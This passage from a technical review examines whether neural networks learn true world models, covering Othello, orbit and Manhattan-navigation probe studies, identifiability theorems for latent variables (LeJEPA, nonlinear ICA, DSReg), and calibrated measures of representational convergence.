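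Orbits need a modified version of the test because their states, which consist of masses, relative positions and relative velocities, vary continuously. Vafa and colleagues generated 100 small tasks whose answers were simple functions of the state, and compared the fine-tuned networks with an "oracle", a simple learner that received the true state directly. The networks should have given similar answers wherever the oracle did. Instead, they often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for nearly identical ones.

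### Five samples and five laws of gravity

Predicting the force on a planet is a more familiar test, because Newton's law gives the force directly from the state. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network on the eight planets of our solar system, giving it the true force for 1% of the observations. It predicted the force poorly for the rest.

They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force across thousands of simulated systems. To see which law its predictions followed, they used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran the search on five samples of solar systems, and each produced a different formula. In these formulas, m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them.

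| Sample | Formula that best fitted the predicted force |
|---|---|
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |
| True law | m₁m₂/r² |

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance. When the researchers ran the same search on the oracle's predictions, it found the correct law in all five samples, so the search was capable of finding it.

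All five formulas in the table describe one fine-tuned network's predictions on different samples of 1,000 points. The search must return some formula even when the predictions follow no short law, and that formula is likely to change with the sample. The evidence therefore supports the claim that the network's force predictions follow no single simple law, but not the stronger claim that the network contains five separate laws.

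One objection is that the network could not have learned a planet's mass from its orbit, though it needed the mass to predict the force. A planet's acceleration doesn't depend on its own mass, so in this simulation the mass doesn't affect the path. But the force is proportional to the mass, and the masses varied by a factor of up to 10,000.

The study partly answers this objection. In the solar system test, the researchers rescaled the forces for each planet to remove the effect of its mass, and the predictions were still poor. In the larger test, they revealed the force at two points on every test orbit, which is enough to work out the missing constant. They trained a separate network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where both masses affect the motion. Its predictions followed m₁/exp(r), which is also wrong.

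Another possible explanation is the way the network receives positions. *From Kepler to Newton* found that the released network's 7,000 position bins started training as unrelated random vectors. After training, a linear probe recovered each coordinate from those vectors with an R² of only about 0.86. A circular orbit drawn from the recovered positions came out as four fuzzy clouds, too imprecise for calculating distances from the sun.

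The model could still encode the position nonlinearly or in later layers. Even so, part of the failure probably comes from this design, and the same researchers got transformers to learn force-based dynamics after changing it. The study therefore shows that a model can predict almost perfectly without learning the law, but not that transformers can't learn it.

### Lines, boards and legal moves

Vafa and colleagues ran the same probe on the line of positions and on the board game Othello, using five types of network. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and a player who traps the opponent's discs flips them to the other colour. The networks received only lists of moves from 20 million games.

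The networks' top prediction was a legal move 99.2% to 99.9% of the time in Othello and 100% of the time on the line. The perfect score on the line is weak evidence, however, because staying put is legal everywhere, so a network that always predicted "stay" would also score 100%.

On a line with five positions, the transformer scored 0.48 for agreement and 0.68 for separation. The best network, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running memory, scored 0.78 and 0.92. Scores were high with two positions and fell as the number grew to five. In Othello, a transformer trained on 20 million games did no better on these measures than one with no training on the game. The trained transformer scored 0.70 for agreement and 0.62 for separation, and the other scored 0.71 and 0.84.

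The researchers then found that all five types of network were worse at separating states that had the same legal moves. On the line, positions 2, 3 and 4 all allow the same three moves, and two different Othello boards can also have the same legal moves. The transformer's Othello score was 0.46 for boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for boards with different ones.

When the researchers fine-tuned one network to draw the whole board, it often drew boards that contained mistakes but had exactly the same legal moves as the real board. They conclude that the networks often recover only enough of the board to find the legal moves. Training a network to predict the next move rewards it for recovering that much, but not for recovering the rest.

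### What probes find inside Othello networks

Earlier work on Othello supports the opposite view. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves without showing it the rules or a board. A later version, described in *From States to Dynamics* (2026), has 25 million parameters and learned from 20 million games of random legal moves.

Li and colleagues trained probes to predict the contents of each square from the network's representation. According to *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), nonlinear probes were 88% to 98% accurate and linear ones 76% to 79%. Li and colleagues also edited the representation to encode a slightly different board, and the network then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. The edits are stronger evidence than the probes because they show that the network uses its representation of the board to choose moves.

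*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the concern that a nonlinear probe can do its own calculations, so the probe, rather than the network, may have worked out the board. Neel Nanda and colleagues addressed this by finding a representation of the board that a linear probe could read. Their probe worked when it classified each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, but not when it classified discs as black or white. Editing the representation along these directions changed the predicted moves accordingly.

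A probe could also score well on many squares without tracking flips, the game's central rule, because a disc that has not been flipped keeps the colour of the player who placed it. *How High Is 0.6?* re-examined the released network against a baseline that ignores flips, and concluded that the case for a world model is strongest when the probe classifies discs by player instead of colour.

Other re-examinations have mostly supported the original claim. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and used an unsupervised method to recover the board layout with up to 99% accuracy. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises earlier findings that the network first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to find legal moves.

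The two sets of results don't directly contradict each other. The probes and edits show that an Othello network represents the board and uses this representation for the task it learned, but the inductive bias probe shows that the network doesn't reliably use it when learning something new from a few examples.

### Is fine-tuning on a small dataset a fair test?

Vafa and colleagues argue that people use foundation models by adapting them to new tasks, so a test should measure how well the models adapt. They found that networks with better probe scores tended to do better on three new Othello tasks, including judging which colour has more discs. The correlations ranged from 0.46 to 0.97 but were based on only a few networks.

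Those same tasks also give a reason for doubt. The transformer trained on Othello was 96% accurate at judging which colour has more discs, compared with 75% for one that had not trained on the game, and it also did better on the other two tasks. So its training had taught it something useful about the board, although the inductive bias probe showed no benefit.

The random labels may explain the difference. Each board's label is independent of the others, so two boards that differ by one disc are as likely to get opposite labels as matching ones. A network that represents the board square by square will naturally give similar boards similar answers, and the separation score penalizes this. The orbit version is less open to this objection because its tasks vary smoothly with the state.

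The result also depends on the amount of fine-tuning data. With 10 labelled examples, the Othello transformer scored 0.86 for agreement and 0.36 for separation, and with 500 it scored 0.58 and 0.85. No amount of data the researchers tried brought both scores close to 1, so the choice of 100 examples doesn't fully explain the weakness, though the exact scores mean little on their own.

Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) without fine-tuning them. They gave each model the coordinates of an orbit with 450 observations and the force at ten of them, and asked it to fill in the rest. Most of the results were poor, even though Newton's law is surely common in these models' training text. However, the prompt didn't say that the missing numbers were forces, and the test covered only five solar systems.

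The probe is a reasonable test of whether a network uses the true state when it learns a new task. But fine-tuning may not use information the network contains, so the probe is a poor test of whether the network contains the state at all.

### Directions through Manhattan

The same research group had already raised a separate doubt about how to measure success on the original task. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove that a network has recovered the rules of its world if it identifies exactly which moves are possible after every sequence. They also show that a network can be nearly right about those moves without having recovered the rules.

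One example is a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players keep dropping discs until the board is full. A model that picks a column at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. Telling two board states apart often requires looking several moves ahead.

They applied this idea to Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave an origin, a destination and a list of directions, such as north or southeast. The origins and destinations came from real taxi rides, and they generated the routes between them in three ways: the shortest path, the shortest path after slightly changing the street lengths, and random wandering. The transformers had up to 1.5 billion parameters and learned from up to 4.7 billion tokens.

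The networks did very well by the usual measures. Nearly 100% of their predicted turns were legal, and probes identified the current intersection in at least 91% of cases. The network trained on shortest paths found the shortest route between new pairs of places 97% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues then compared pairs of routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. Both routes have the same legal continuations, so a network that has learned the map should accept the same continuations after either one. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the shortest-path network scored 0.10, the network with altered street lengths scored 0.05 and the random-walk network scored 0.50. They also tested whether the networks could tell different locations apart, and only the random-walk network did this well.

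The researchers reconstructed the map implied by a network's directions by sampling 6,400 pairs of places and drawing the streets that its routes would require. Even the random-walk network produced streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. As a check, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's own errors, and the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

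Some of the networks handled detours poorly. The researchers replaced some of each network's chosen turns with the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability, always leaving a way to reach the destination. With no detours, 99% of the shortest-path network's routes were valid. This fell to 66% when they replaced 1% of turns, and to 6% when they replaced 10%. The random-walk network did much better, with 51% of its routes valid even when they replaced 75% of turns.

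### A good map that the network sometimes misreads

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined these networks' internal representations and reached a different conclusion about the random-walk network. They found that it represented nearly every intersection. For 99.6% of intersections, they could identify the taxi's location from the network's representation with at least 90% accuracy. A probe for streets predicted the correct next intersection 89% of the time on intersections it had not trained on.

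The network also used this map. When the researchers edited its representation to place the taxi at an intersection next to the destination, it usually chose the turn that would be correct from there. The edit worked in more than half of the trials for 94% of the intersections they could test.

They trace the strange implied map to how the network stores locations. It represents thousands of intersections as overlapping directions in a much smaller space, which is called superposition. When the signal for the current intersection weakens, the network can confuse that intersection with another. This happens mostly when a ride has already taken at least 60 moves and the destination is still at least 20 moves away. Such cases make up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the routes used to draw the map. Strengthening the correct signal raised the share of rides without an illegal move from 91.5%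 to 97.3%.

The comparison of paired routes was affected in the same way. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs, including 94 that failed the test, and found that the network represented the correct shared intersection every time. It made its mistakes later, on difficult continuations.

Their work also gives another reading of the Othello result. The Manhattan network still distinguished individual intersections, though it placed those with the same legal moves close together, which could look like merging them. This arrangement helped, because a network that briefly confuses two such intersections will still choose a legal turn.

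The reply's defense does not extend to the networks trained on shortest paths. One of these found the true shortest route 97% of the time, but Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections in it, and the street probe was right 24% of the time. When they repeated the detour test with 75% of turns replaced, none of its routes succeeded. This is probably the clearest example in the Manhattan work of excellent prediction without the underlying structure. The random-walk network supports the narrower point that a network can contain a good map and still fail to use it reliably in unfamiliar conditions.

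### The same picture from different networks

Networks with equally accurate outputs can also differ in their internal organisation. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, 2025) compared small networks that each draw a single picture by taking a pixel's position and returning its colour. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors repeatedly picked the images they liked and the software bred new variations from them. The researchers used gradient descent, the standard training method, to train others to draw the same pictures.

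The position is the only input, so the researchers could plot each unit's activity across all positions as a picture and see what the unit contributed. The bred networks were fairly orderly, with different units handling recognisable parts or symmetries of the image, and changing a single connection could alter one feature in a sensible way. The trained networks drew the same image from a disorderly patchwork, and changing a connection usually distorted it. Kumar and colleagues call this disorder a fractured entangled representation, because one regularity is split across separate parts of the network while unrelated features are mixed together.

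Even a test of every output pixel would not reveal this difference. The disorder becomes visible only when someone looks inside the network or changes it, for example by training it further. But drawing one picture is a single task, and Huh and colleagues expect convergence only from networks that have to do many tasks. Kumar and colleagues suggest that similar disorder may limit how well large models generalise and keep learning, but their experiment doesn't test large models.

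## Conditions under which the best-fitting model must recover the latent variables

The networks that Vafa and Kumar tested fitted their data closely but were still wrong or disorderly inside. Experiments on imperfect networks can't show whether better training would have fixed them. A third group of researchers avoids this problem by assuming perfect training and asking whether the latent structure is then identifiable. That depends on the world, the training objective and the data, and without assumptions about these, the structure is not identifiable.

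### What a perfect fit leaves open

Data may determine only a combination of the hidden quantities, as the early infections in the epidemic model determined only β − 1/D. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) explain in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* why a similar problem arises for Gaussian (bell-shaped) hidden variables, even with unlimited data.

Suppose that pictures of a lamp depend on its position s₁ and its brightness s₂, which vary independently, and that each has a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Now rotate the pair by 45 degrees:

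u₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and u₂ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2

The new variables u₁ and u₂ are each Gaussian with mean 0 and variance ½ + ½ = 1. Their covariance is ½(1 − 1) = 0, and because they are jointly Gaussian, this means they are independent. So u₁ and u₂ together have the same distribution as s₁ and s₂. A model could use u₁ and u₂ as its hidden variables, undo the rotation when it draws the picture, and produce every picture with the right probability. But increasing u₁ alone would both move the lamp and brighten it.

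A rotation preserves the distances between states, but other transformations change them while keeping the distribution the same. Klindt and colleagues use one that turns each point around the origin by an angle proportional to its distance from the origin, so points at distance 0.5 turn by 90 degrees and points at distance 1 turn by 180 degrees. Each ring of points around the origin rotates as a whole, so the Gaussian distribution is unchanged, but a straight line through the origin becomes a spiral.

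If the observations are weighted sums of independent, non-Gaussian hidden variables, independent component analysis (ICA) recovers those variables up to their order, sign and scale. For nonlinear mixtures, *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1998) proves that if nothing limits the mixing function, infinitely many different sets of independent variables could have produced the same observations.

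Their construction turns any two variables into independent ones. For example, people's heights and weights are correlated, but each weight can be replaced with its percentile among people of the same height. The percentile is spread evenly from 0 to 100 at every height, so it is independent of height, and height and percentile together still determine weight. If independence were the only test, height would therefore count as a true hidden variable. The same construction works starting from weight, or from the brightness of a single pixel in an image.

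Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, extended this to disentanglement, where each number in a representation follows one factor of variation, such as an object's colour. They proved that for any set of two or more independent hidden variables, infinitely many invertible transformations keep the distribution the same and make every new variable depend on every old one. A method that uses only the observations can't distinguish the original variables from the transformed ones, so a representation that is disentangled for one set is entangled for the other. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that this holds even with infinite data.

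The theorem covers arbitrary worlds, but the real one may have structure that a suitable method can exploit. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of simple images, with 50 random starting points for each setting. The random starting point and the tuning settings seemed to matter more than the method, and the researchers found no way to pick out the good models without the true labels. They also found no evidence that disentangled models needed fewer examples to learn later tasks, so this kind of recovery may matter less for some uses than its supporters expect.

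### Extra information that rules out the wrong variables

Extra information, such as how the lamp changes between video frames, can help. Suppose the lamp's position has a correlation of 0.9 from one frame to the next, and its brightness has a correlation of 0.5. Then u₁ in one frame has a covariance of ½(0.9 − 0.5) = 0.2 with u₂ in the next. The true variables have no such covariance, so a learner that looks for variables that are independent of each other across time can reject the rotated pair. If both correlations were 0.9, the covariance would be zero and the rotation would be undetectable again.

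Interventions help in a similar way. If an experimenter moves the lamp but keeps its brightness fixed, only one true variable changes, while both rotated variables change. Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026) note in *DSReg* that researchers have used interventions to prove recovery even when the hidden variables depend on one another.

Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, bring several kinds of extra information into one theorem. Alongside each observation x, the learner receives an auxiliary variable u, which could be the previous frame, the time of the recording, a class label or the sound that goes with an image. It then learns to distinguish real pairs (x, u) from pairs in which u comes from a different observation. This is close to the contrastive training that Huh and colleagues analysed, but the theorem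 gives conditions under which the hidden variables themselves appear. It assumes the following:

1. There are n hidden variables s and n observed ones, with x = g(s), where g is smooth and invertible and has a smooth inverse. The hidden variables are independent once u is fixed, so that log p(s|u) = q₁(s₁, u) + … + qₙ(sₙ, u).
2. Each function qᵢ is sufficiently smooth in sᵢ for every fixed u.
3. The auxiliary variable has varied enough effects. For any point y, let w(y, u) be the list of the first and second derivatives of each qᵢ at yᵢ, which makes 2n numbers. There must be 2n + 1 values of u, from u₀ to u₂ₙ, for which the 2n differences w(y, uⱼ) − w(y, u₀) are linearly independent.
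4. The learner is a logistic regression that scores each pair by ψ₁(h₁(x), u) + … + ψₙ(hₙ(x), u), and its functions hᵢ and ψᵢ can approximate any function.
5. The learned map h = (h₁, …, hₙ) is smooth and invertible and has a smooth inverse.

In the limit of infinite data, each hᵢ(x) is then an invertible function of a single true hidden variable. The learner would separate the lamp's position from its brightness, though it might measure position on a stretched scale.

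Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner call the third condition variability and consider it the only one that isn't weak or natural. It requires at least five values of u for two hidden variables and 21 for ten, and these values must also change the hidden variables in different ways. If u is the previous frame and only shifts the mean of each Gaussian variable, the second derivatives are the same for every u. Half of the entries in every difference are then zero, so the condition fails no matter how many frames the learner sees. In simple cases like this, the model may recover only a linear mixture of the variables.

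### Why LeJEPA's best solution is a rotation of the truth

Klindt and colleagues prove a result about LeJEPA, a training method already in use that Balestriero and LeCun designed. LeJEPA is a version of the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, a network that learns by predicting the representation of one observation from that of a related one, without predicting pixels. It trains on pairs of related views, such as two nearby video frames, to give both views nearly the same representation while keeping the representations of the whole dataset in a standard Gaussian distribution. Without the Gaussian requirement, the network could succeed trivially by giving every input the same representation.

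The theorem assumes that the hidden variables s are independent, each with a Gaussian distribution of mean 0 and variance 1, and that the second view has the hidden variables

s′ = ρs + √(1 − ρ²) η

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the views. Let h(s) be the representation that the encoder computes from the observation g(s). In its ideal form, the objective is to minimise the average of ‖h(s′) − h(s)‖² while h(s) keeps the standard Gaussian distribution. Each coordinate of h has variance 1, so its average squared difference between the views is 2 − 2c, where c is its correlation between them. Making the views agree therefore means making each coordinate as highly correlated as possible.

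Any function of Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1 splits into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, called Hermite polynomials. If these parts have shares w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on of the variance, the correlation between the views is

c = w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + …

With ρ = 0.9, a purely linear coordinate has a correlation of 0.9 between the views, a purely quadratic one 0.81 and a purely cubic one 0.729. A coordinate that is 80% linear and 20% cubic has a correlation of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.729, or about 0.866. Any nonlinear part lowers the correlation, so the best coordinates are all linear. The Gaussian constraint then forces the linear map to be a rotation or reflection. The spiral, for example, satisfies the Gaussian constraint, but its coordinates agree less between the views.

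Klindt and colleagues checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematics, taking some standard lemmas as given. The result applies to any encoder, and the transition from one view to the next is also correct in the rotated coordinates. However, the transition is very simple, with each variable drifting noisily toward its average, independently of the others.

They also prove a converse for worlds whose hidden variables are independent, have the same distribution in both views, and change by a fixed rule plus independent noise. If every best representation of such a world is a linear function of the hidden variables, those variables must be Gaussian. The best coordinate is a linear function of a hidden variable only if the slope of that variable's log probability density is also linear, and only the Gaussian has this property. With other distributions, the best coordinate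 always increases with the hidden variable along a curve, so it preserves the order of the states but not their spacing.

This is compatible with ICA, even though the Gaussian is the one distribution for which ICA fails. ICA aims to separate the individual variables, which a Gaussian's symmetry prevents, whereas Klindt and colleagues accept any rotation of the variables.

### Nearly optimal training and the Reacher arm

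Real training never reaches the exact optimum, so Klindt and colleagues also bound the error of a representation that comes close. Let δ be the amount by which the loss exceeds its minimum, and let ε measure how far the representation's covariances are from those of a standard Gaussian. Define D = δ/(2ρ(1 − ρ)). For some rotation Q, the average of ‖h(s) − Qs‖² is at most

D + (ε + D)²

Quadratic curvature raises the loss least, but it still lowers the correlation from ρ to ρ², so a model with a small excess loss can have only a little curvature. With ρ = 0.9, δ = 0.018 and ε = 0.05, D is 0.1 and the bound is about 0.12. For ten hidden variables with a total variance of 10, that is an error of about 1%. If the views are nearly identical, with ρ = 0.99, the same δ and ε give a bound of about 1.8, which is a much weaker guarantee. The bound doesn't specify how many examples or how much computing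 power a network needs to reach a given δ.

In simulations that met the assumptions, the method recovered up to 2,048 hidden variables with an R² above 0.999. At 4,096 variables, R² fell to about 0.66, but raising the number of examples per training step from 256 to 1,024 restored it to above 0.999. Scale helps here because the best-fitting model already recovers the true variables.

Klindt and colleagues then tested Reacher, a simulated robot arm whose hidden variables are the angles of its two joints. They trained an image encoder on pictures of the arm. When they drew the angles from the Gaussian process in the theorem, R² reached 0.95. When they instead used 10,000 episodes in which a trained controller moved the arm toward goals, a linear function of the true angles never explained more than 50% of the representation, whatever the gap between the paired frames. With frames one step apart,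 a linear probe could not recover the second joint's angle at all (R² of −0.03). At the best gap, eight frames, the probe recovered both angles with an R² of about 0.8.

The arm and the rendering were the same in both conditions, and only the motion differed. The goal-directed motion broke several assumptions at once, because the angles were not Gaussian, the joints moved at different speeds and the angles wrapped around, so the experiment doesn't show which violation hurt recovery. The goal-directed motion also made planning worse. Over 30 random pairs of start and goal, straight lines in the representation learned from Gaussian motion gave paths about as short as those planned with the true angles, while straight lines in the representation learned from goal-directed motion gave longer paths.

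### Separating the individual variables

Even when LeJEPA succeeds, each number in the representation may mix several true variables. Zheng and colleagues describe a household robot that has to slide a cup while keeping a knife still. If one learned variable mixes the two positions, changing it moves both objects. No test of the representation's distribution can find the axes that match the true variables, because rotating the Gaussian leaves its distribution unchanged.

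Their method, DSReg, uses how the observations depend on the hidden variables. Suppose the lamp's position affects only pixels 1 and 2, and a second lamp's brightness affects only pixels 3 and 4, so there are four links between variables and pixels. After a 45-degree rotation, each of the two mixed variables affects all four pixels, so there are eight links. DSReg searches for the rotation that leaves the fewest links. In practice, it estimates the links by regression around many sample points and minimises their total size, without retraining the encoder.

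The method relies on a condition called structural diversity, in which no two hidden variables affect exactly the same set of observed quantities. The sets may overlap, and one may contain another, so the condition allows a lighting variable that affects every pixel. Zheng and colleagues prove that, if the effects also don't cancel out exactly, the rotation with the fewest links recovers each true variable separately, up to order and sign. In their simulations, DSReg succeeded when the sets differed by a single quantity. When two variables affected identical sets, it recovered them only as a mixed pair.

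The condition can fail in ordinary scenes, though Zheng and colleagues call it mild. If a ball can appear anywhere in a picture, its horizontal and vertical positions affect the same pixels, so raw pixels would not separate them. DSReg also depends on the assumptions of the LeJEPA theorem. On one set of rendered shapes, the encoder had only partly recovered the state, which limited what DSReg could achieve. On other rendered images, DSReg matched a rotation that the researchers fitted using the true variables. They have not yet tested it on a physical robot.

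### Two models with the same outputs

Most large models learn by predicting a word or a label, and the best-known theorem about them compares two trained models with each other. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) covers models that turn an input x into a representation f(x), give each possible output y a vector v(y), and assign y a probability proportional to exp(f(x) · v(y)). Language models such as GPT-2 have this form, with the next word as y. Roeder and colleagues prove that if two such models give the same probabilities for every input, their representations are linear functions of each other.

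Suppose two models give the same odds for the next word, each model's representation f(x) has two numbers, and the possible next words are "cat", "dog" and "car". In each model, the logarithm of the odds of "cat" against "dog" is f(x) · (v(cat) − v(dog)), and the odds of "cat" against "car" give a second equation. These two equations determine the two numbers in f(x), as long as the three word vectors don't all lie on one line. Each model's representation is therefore a linear function of the same two log odds, and so of the other model's representation. In general, a representation with M numbers needs at least M + 1 sufficiently different outputs, which language models easily have.

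Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. The models' last layers, which the theorem covers, were much closer to linear functions of each other than their earlier layers were. In a separate experiment on small images, retrained networks became more similar with more data and with wider layers.

The theorem's apparent support for convergence is limited because it doesn't involve the true hidden variables. Two models that learned the same shortcut would satisfy it just as well. A linear map can also stretch some directions far more than others, so two models that satisfy the theorem may disagree about which items are nearest neighbours.

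The theorem also requires the two models' probabilities to be exactly equal. The usual measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove that two models' representations can be far from any linear relation even when the KL divergence between the models is arbitrarily small.

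This happens because the KL divergence weights each output by its probability, so it can be small even when two models disagree sharply about unlikely outputs. Suppose one model gives a picture a 99.99% chance of being a cat, 0.009% of being a dog and 0.001% of being a ship, and another model swaps the last two. The KL divergence between them is only about 0.0002. But the odds of dog against ship are 9 to 1 in the first model and 1 to 9 in the second, and the proof by Roeder and colleagues shows that the representation depends on all such odds.

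Nielsen and colleagues built pairs of models in this way and increased the length of the output vectors, which makes the models more confident. They measured similarity with the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when two representations are linear functions of each other and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Length of output vectors | KL divergence | Similarity of representations |
|---|---|---|
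| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 6 | 0.2230 | 0.0007 |
| 12 | 0.0055 | 0.0006 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The same mechanism lets two models with very different representations come arbitrarily close to a perfect training loss, so a near-perfect loss doesn't guarantee near-recovery of the latent variables. With LeJEPA's objective in its Gaussian world, a near-perfect loss does guarantee this, because any given amount of curvature raises the loss by at least a fixed amount.

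The examples in the table are artificial, and the evidence from trained networks is weaker. Nielsen and colleagues trained a ten-class image classifier twice, with a two-dimensional representation. In one run, trucks lay between cars and ships, and in the other they lay between cars and horses. The two models had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), and the similarity between their representations was 0.55. But the KL divergence between their predictions was about 1.1, which is large, so the result shows that models with similar loss can learn different representations, not that models with nearly identical predictions do.

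Nielsen and colleagues also define a stricter distance between models, which compares the log-probabilities of outputs without giving unlikely outputs less weight. If this distance is ε and each representation has M dimensions, the dissimilarity between the two representations is at most 2Mε, on a scale from 0 (a match) to 1. The bound is therefore informative only when ε is below 0.25 for two dimensions, or below about 0.0007 for the 768 dimensions of the smallest GPT-2. In simple classification tasks, wider networks were closer to each other by this distance and had more similar representations. This is consistent with size helping, but the networks were small.

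### How far real data meet the conditions

The theorems that guarantee recovery of the true variables require the strongest assumptions about the world. Independence between variables is a lot to assume of a physical system. A planet's velocity determines how its position changes, and the force at its position determines how its velocity changes, so an orbit violates the assumption that each variable changes independently. In photographs, objects are correlated with their backgrounds, as cows are with grass.

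The observations must also contain enough information to determine every hidden variable. In the LeJEPA theorem, the ideal encoder recovers all of them, which is impossible if the observation leaves one out. A single photograph, for example, does not show a ball's speed. More frames would reveal the speed, but they would not show what is inside a closed box.

Klindt and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know from observations alone whether the world's hidden variables are Gaussian. They argue that the variables that matter for a task are often sums of many small effects, which tend toward a Gaussian. This is plausible for sensor noise but less so for joint angles with hard limits or for whether a door is open. In their tests, recovery was best for Gaussian variables and worsened as the distribution became less Gaussian. They recommend collecting data through exploration that resembles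 a random walk in all directions, which is very different from footage of people and robots pursuing goals.

Nobody knows the number of hidden variables either. In a test with eight hidden variables, encoders with fewer than eight outputs kept only as many dimensions of the state as they had outputs, and adding outputs beyond eight did not improve recovery. The true number could be estimated from how the representation's variance spread across its dimensions.

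On real photographs, the experiments could only test whether a linear probe could read factors that people had labelled. The probe's average accuracy was 67.7% on the LeJEPA encoder, against 65.6% on DINOv2, a vision model trained on far more images. The labelled factors were therefore easier to read from LeJEPA, but this can't show that its representation is a rotation of the true variables, because nobody knows the true variables behind a photograph.

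## Whether representations are in fact converging

The theorems about recovery describe models at or near a perfect fit. Whether the models people actually train are growing more alike has to be measured, and in 2026 several groups re-measured the trend that Huh and colleagues had reported. Part of the dispute is over what "converge" means. It can mean that two models already agree to some degree, or that their agreement grows as models improve, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

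### Why larger networks score higher by chance

A similarity score means little unless we know what two unrelated networks would score. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that for many measures this baseline is above zero and rises with a network's width, the number of values in its representation.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is the clearest case. In its linear form, it takes every coordinate of one representation and every coordinate of the other, works out how the two vary together across the items, and adds up the squares of these covariances. Suppose both representations of n items are pure noise, with d₁ and d₂ independent coordinates of variance 1. Every covariance should be zero, but in a finite sample each comes out slightly above or below, and its square averages 1/(n − 1). There are d₁ × d₂ of these squares, so the total averages

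d₁d₂ / (n − 1)

CKA divides this total by the same kind of total within each representation. For two noise representations of width d over n items, the score is roughly d/(n + d). With 1,024 items, noise of width 128 scores about 0.11 and noise of width 4,096 about 0.8. Coordinates in trained networks are not independent, so the scores differ, but Gröger and colleagues found the same inflation in those networks. They also proved that it persists when the two representations share real structure.

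The mutual nearest-neighbour score largely escapes this problem, because its chance level, k/(n − 1), doesn't depend on width.

Depth inflates both kinds of measure. Researchers rarely know which layers of two networks correspond, so, like Huh and colleagues, they report the best-scoring pair. The more pairs they compare, the higher the best score tends to be by chance. If the chance scores were independent and followed a bell curve, the best of 144 layer pairs (12 layers against 12) would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 1,920 (24 against 80) about 3.4. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, which reduces the effect. But deep networks also tend to be wide, so width and depth both inflate scores for the large models whose convergence is in question.

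### Shuffling the captions

The correction, called null calibration, destroys the pairing on purpose. Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that each image goes with a random one, recompute the score for every pair of layers and keep the maximum, exactly as in the real comparison. They repeat this many times, using the same shuffle for all layers each time. With 200 shuffles and the real score there are 201 values, and the 191st in ascending order becomes the threshold τ, which unrelated networks would exceed at most 5% of the time. The calibrated score is

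(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

where s is the raw score, and it is zero if s falls below τ. A raw CKA of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 shrinks to 0.2, while a neighbour overlap of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.02 only drops to 0.14.

They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same 1,024 Wikipedia images and captions as Huh and colleagues. The correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 before the correction to 0.45 after it. For Procrustes distance, which rotates one representation onto the other and measures the remaining gap, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85.

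Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which items are near each other but not on the overall layout. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Aristotle's writing on relations. It is weaker than the platonic version, since two identical layouts would also have identical neighbours. A version of CKA that counts only close items showed no alignment after calibration, so the models agree on which items are neighbours but not on how far apart those neighbours are.

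This does limited damage to the original case, because Huh and colleagues relied on neighbour overlap, the measure that held up under the correction. The correction also removes a trend without removing all similarity. Other researchers who calibrated in the same way but gave the language models fuller captions found a CKA of about 0.8 between vision and language models.

### Who is near whom, and how near

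*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that neighbour overlap differs from CKA in two ways. Neighbour overlap compares small neighbourhoods and ignores distances, while CKA compares the whole set using numerical similarities. Either difference could explain why the trend in CKA vanished.

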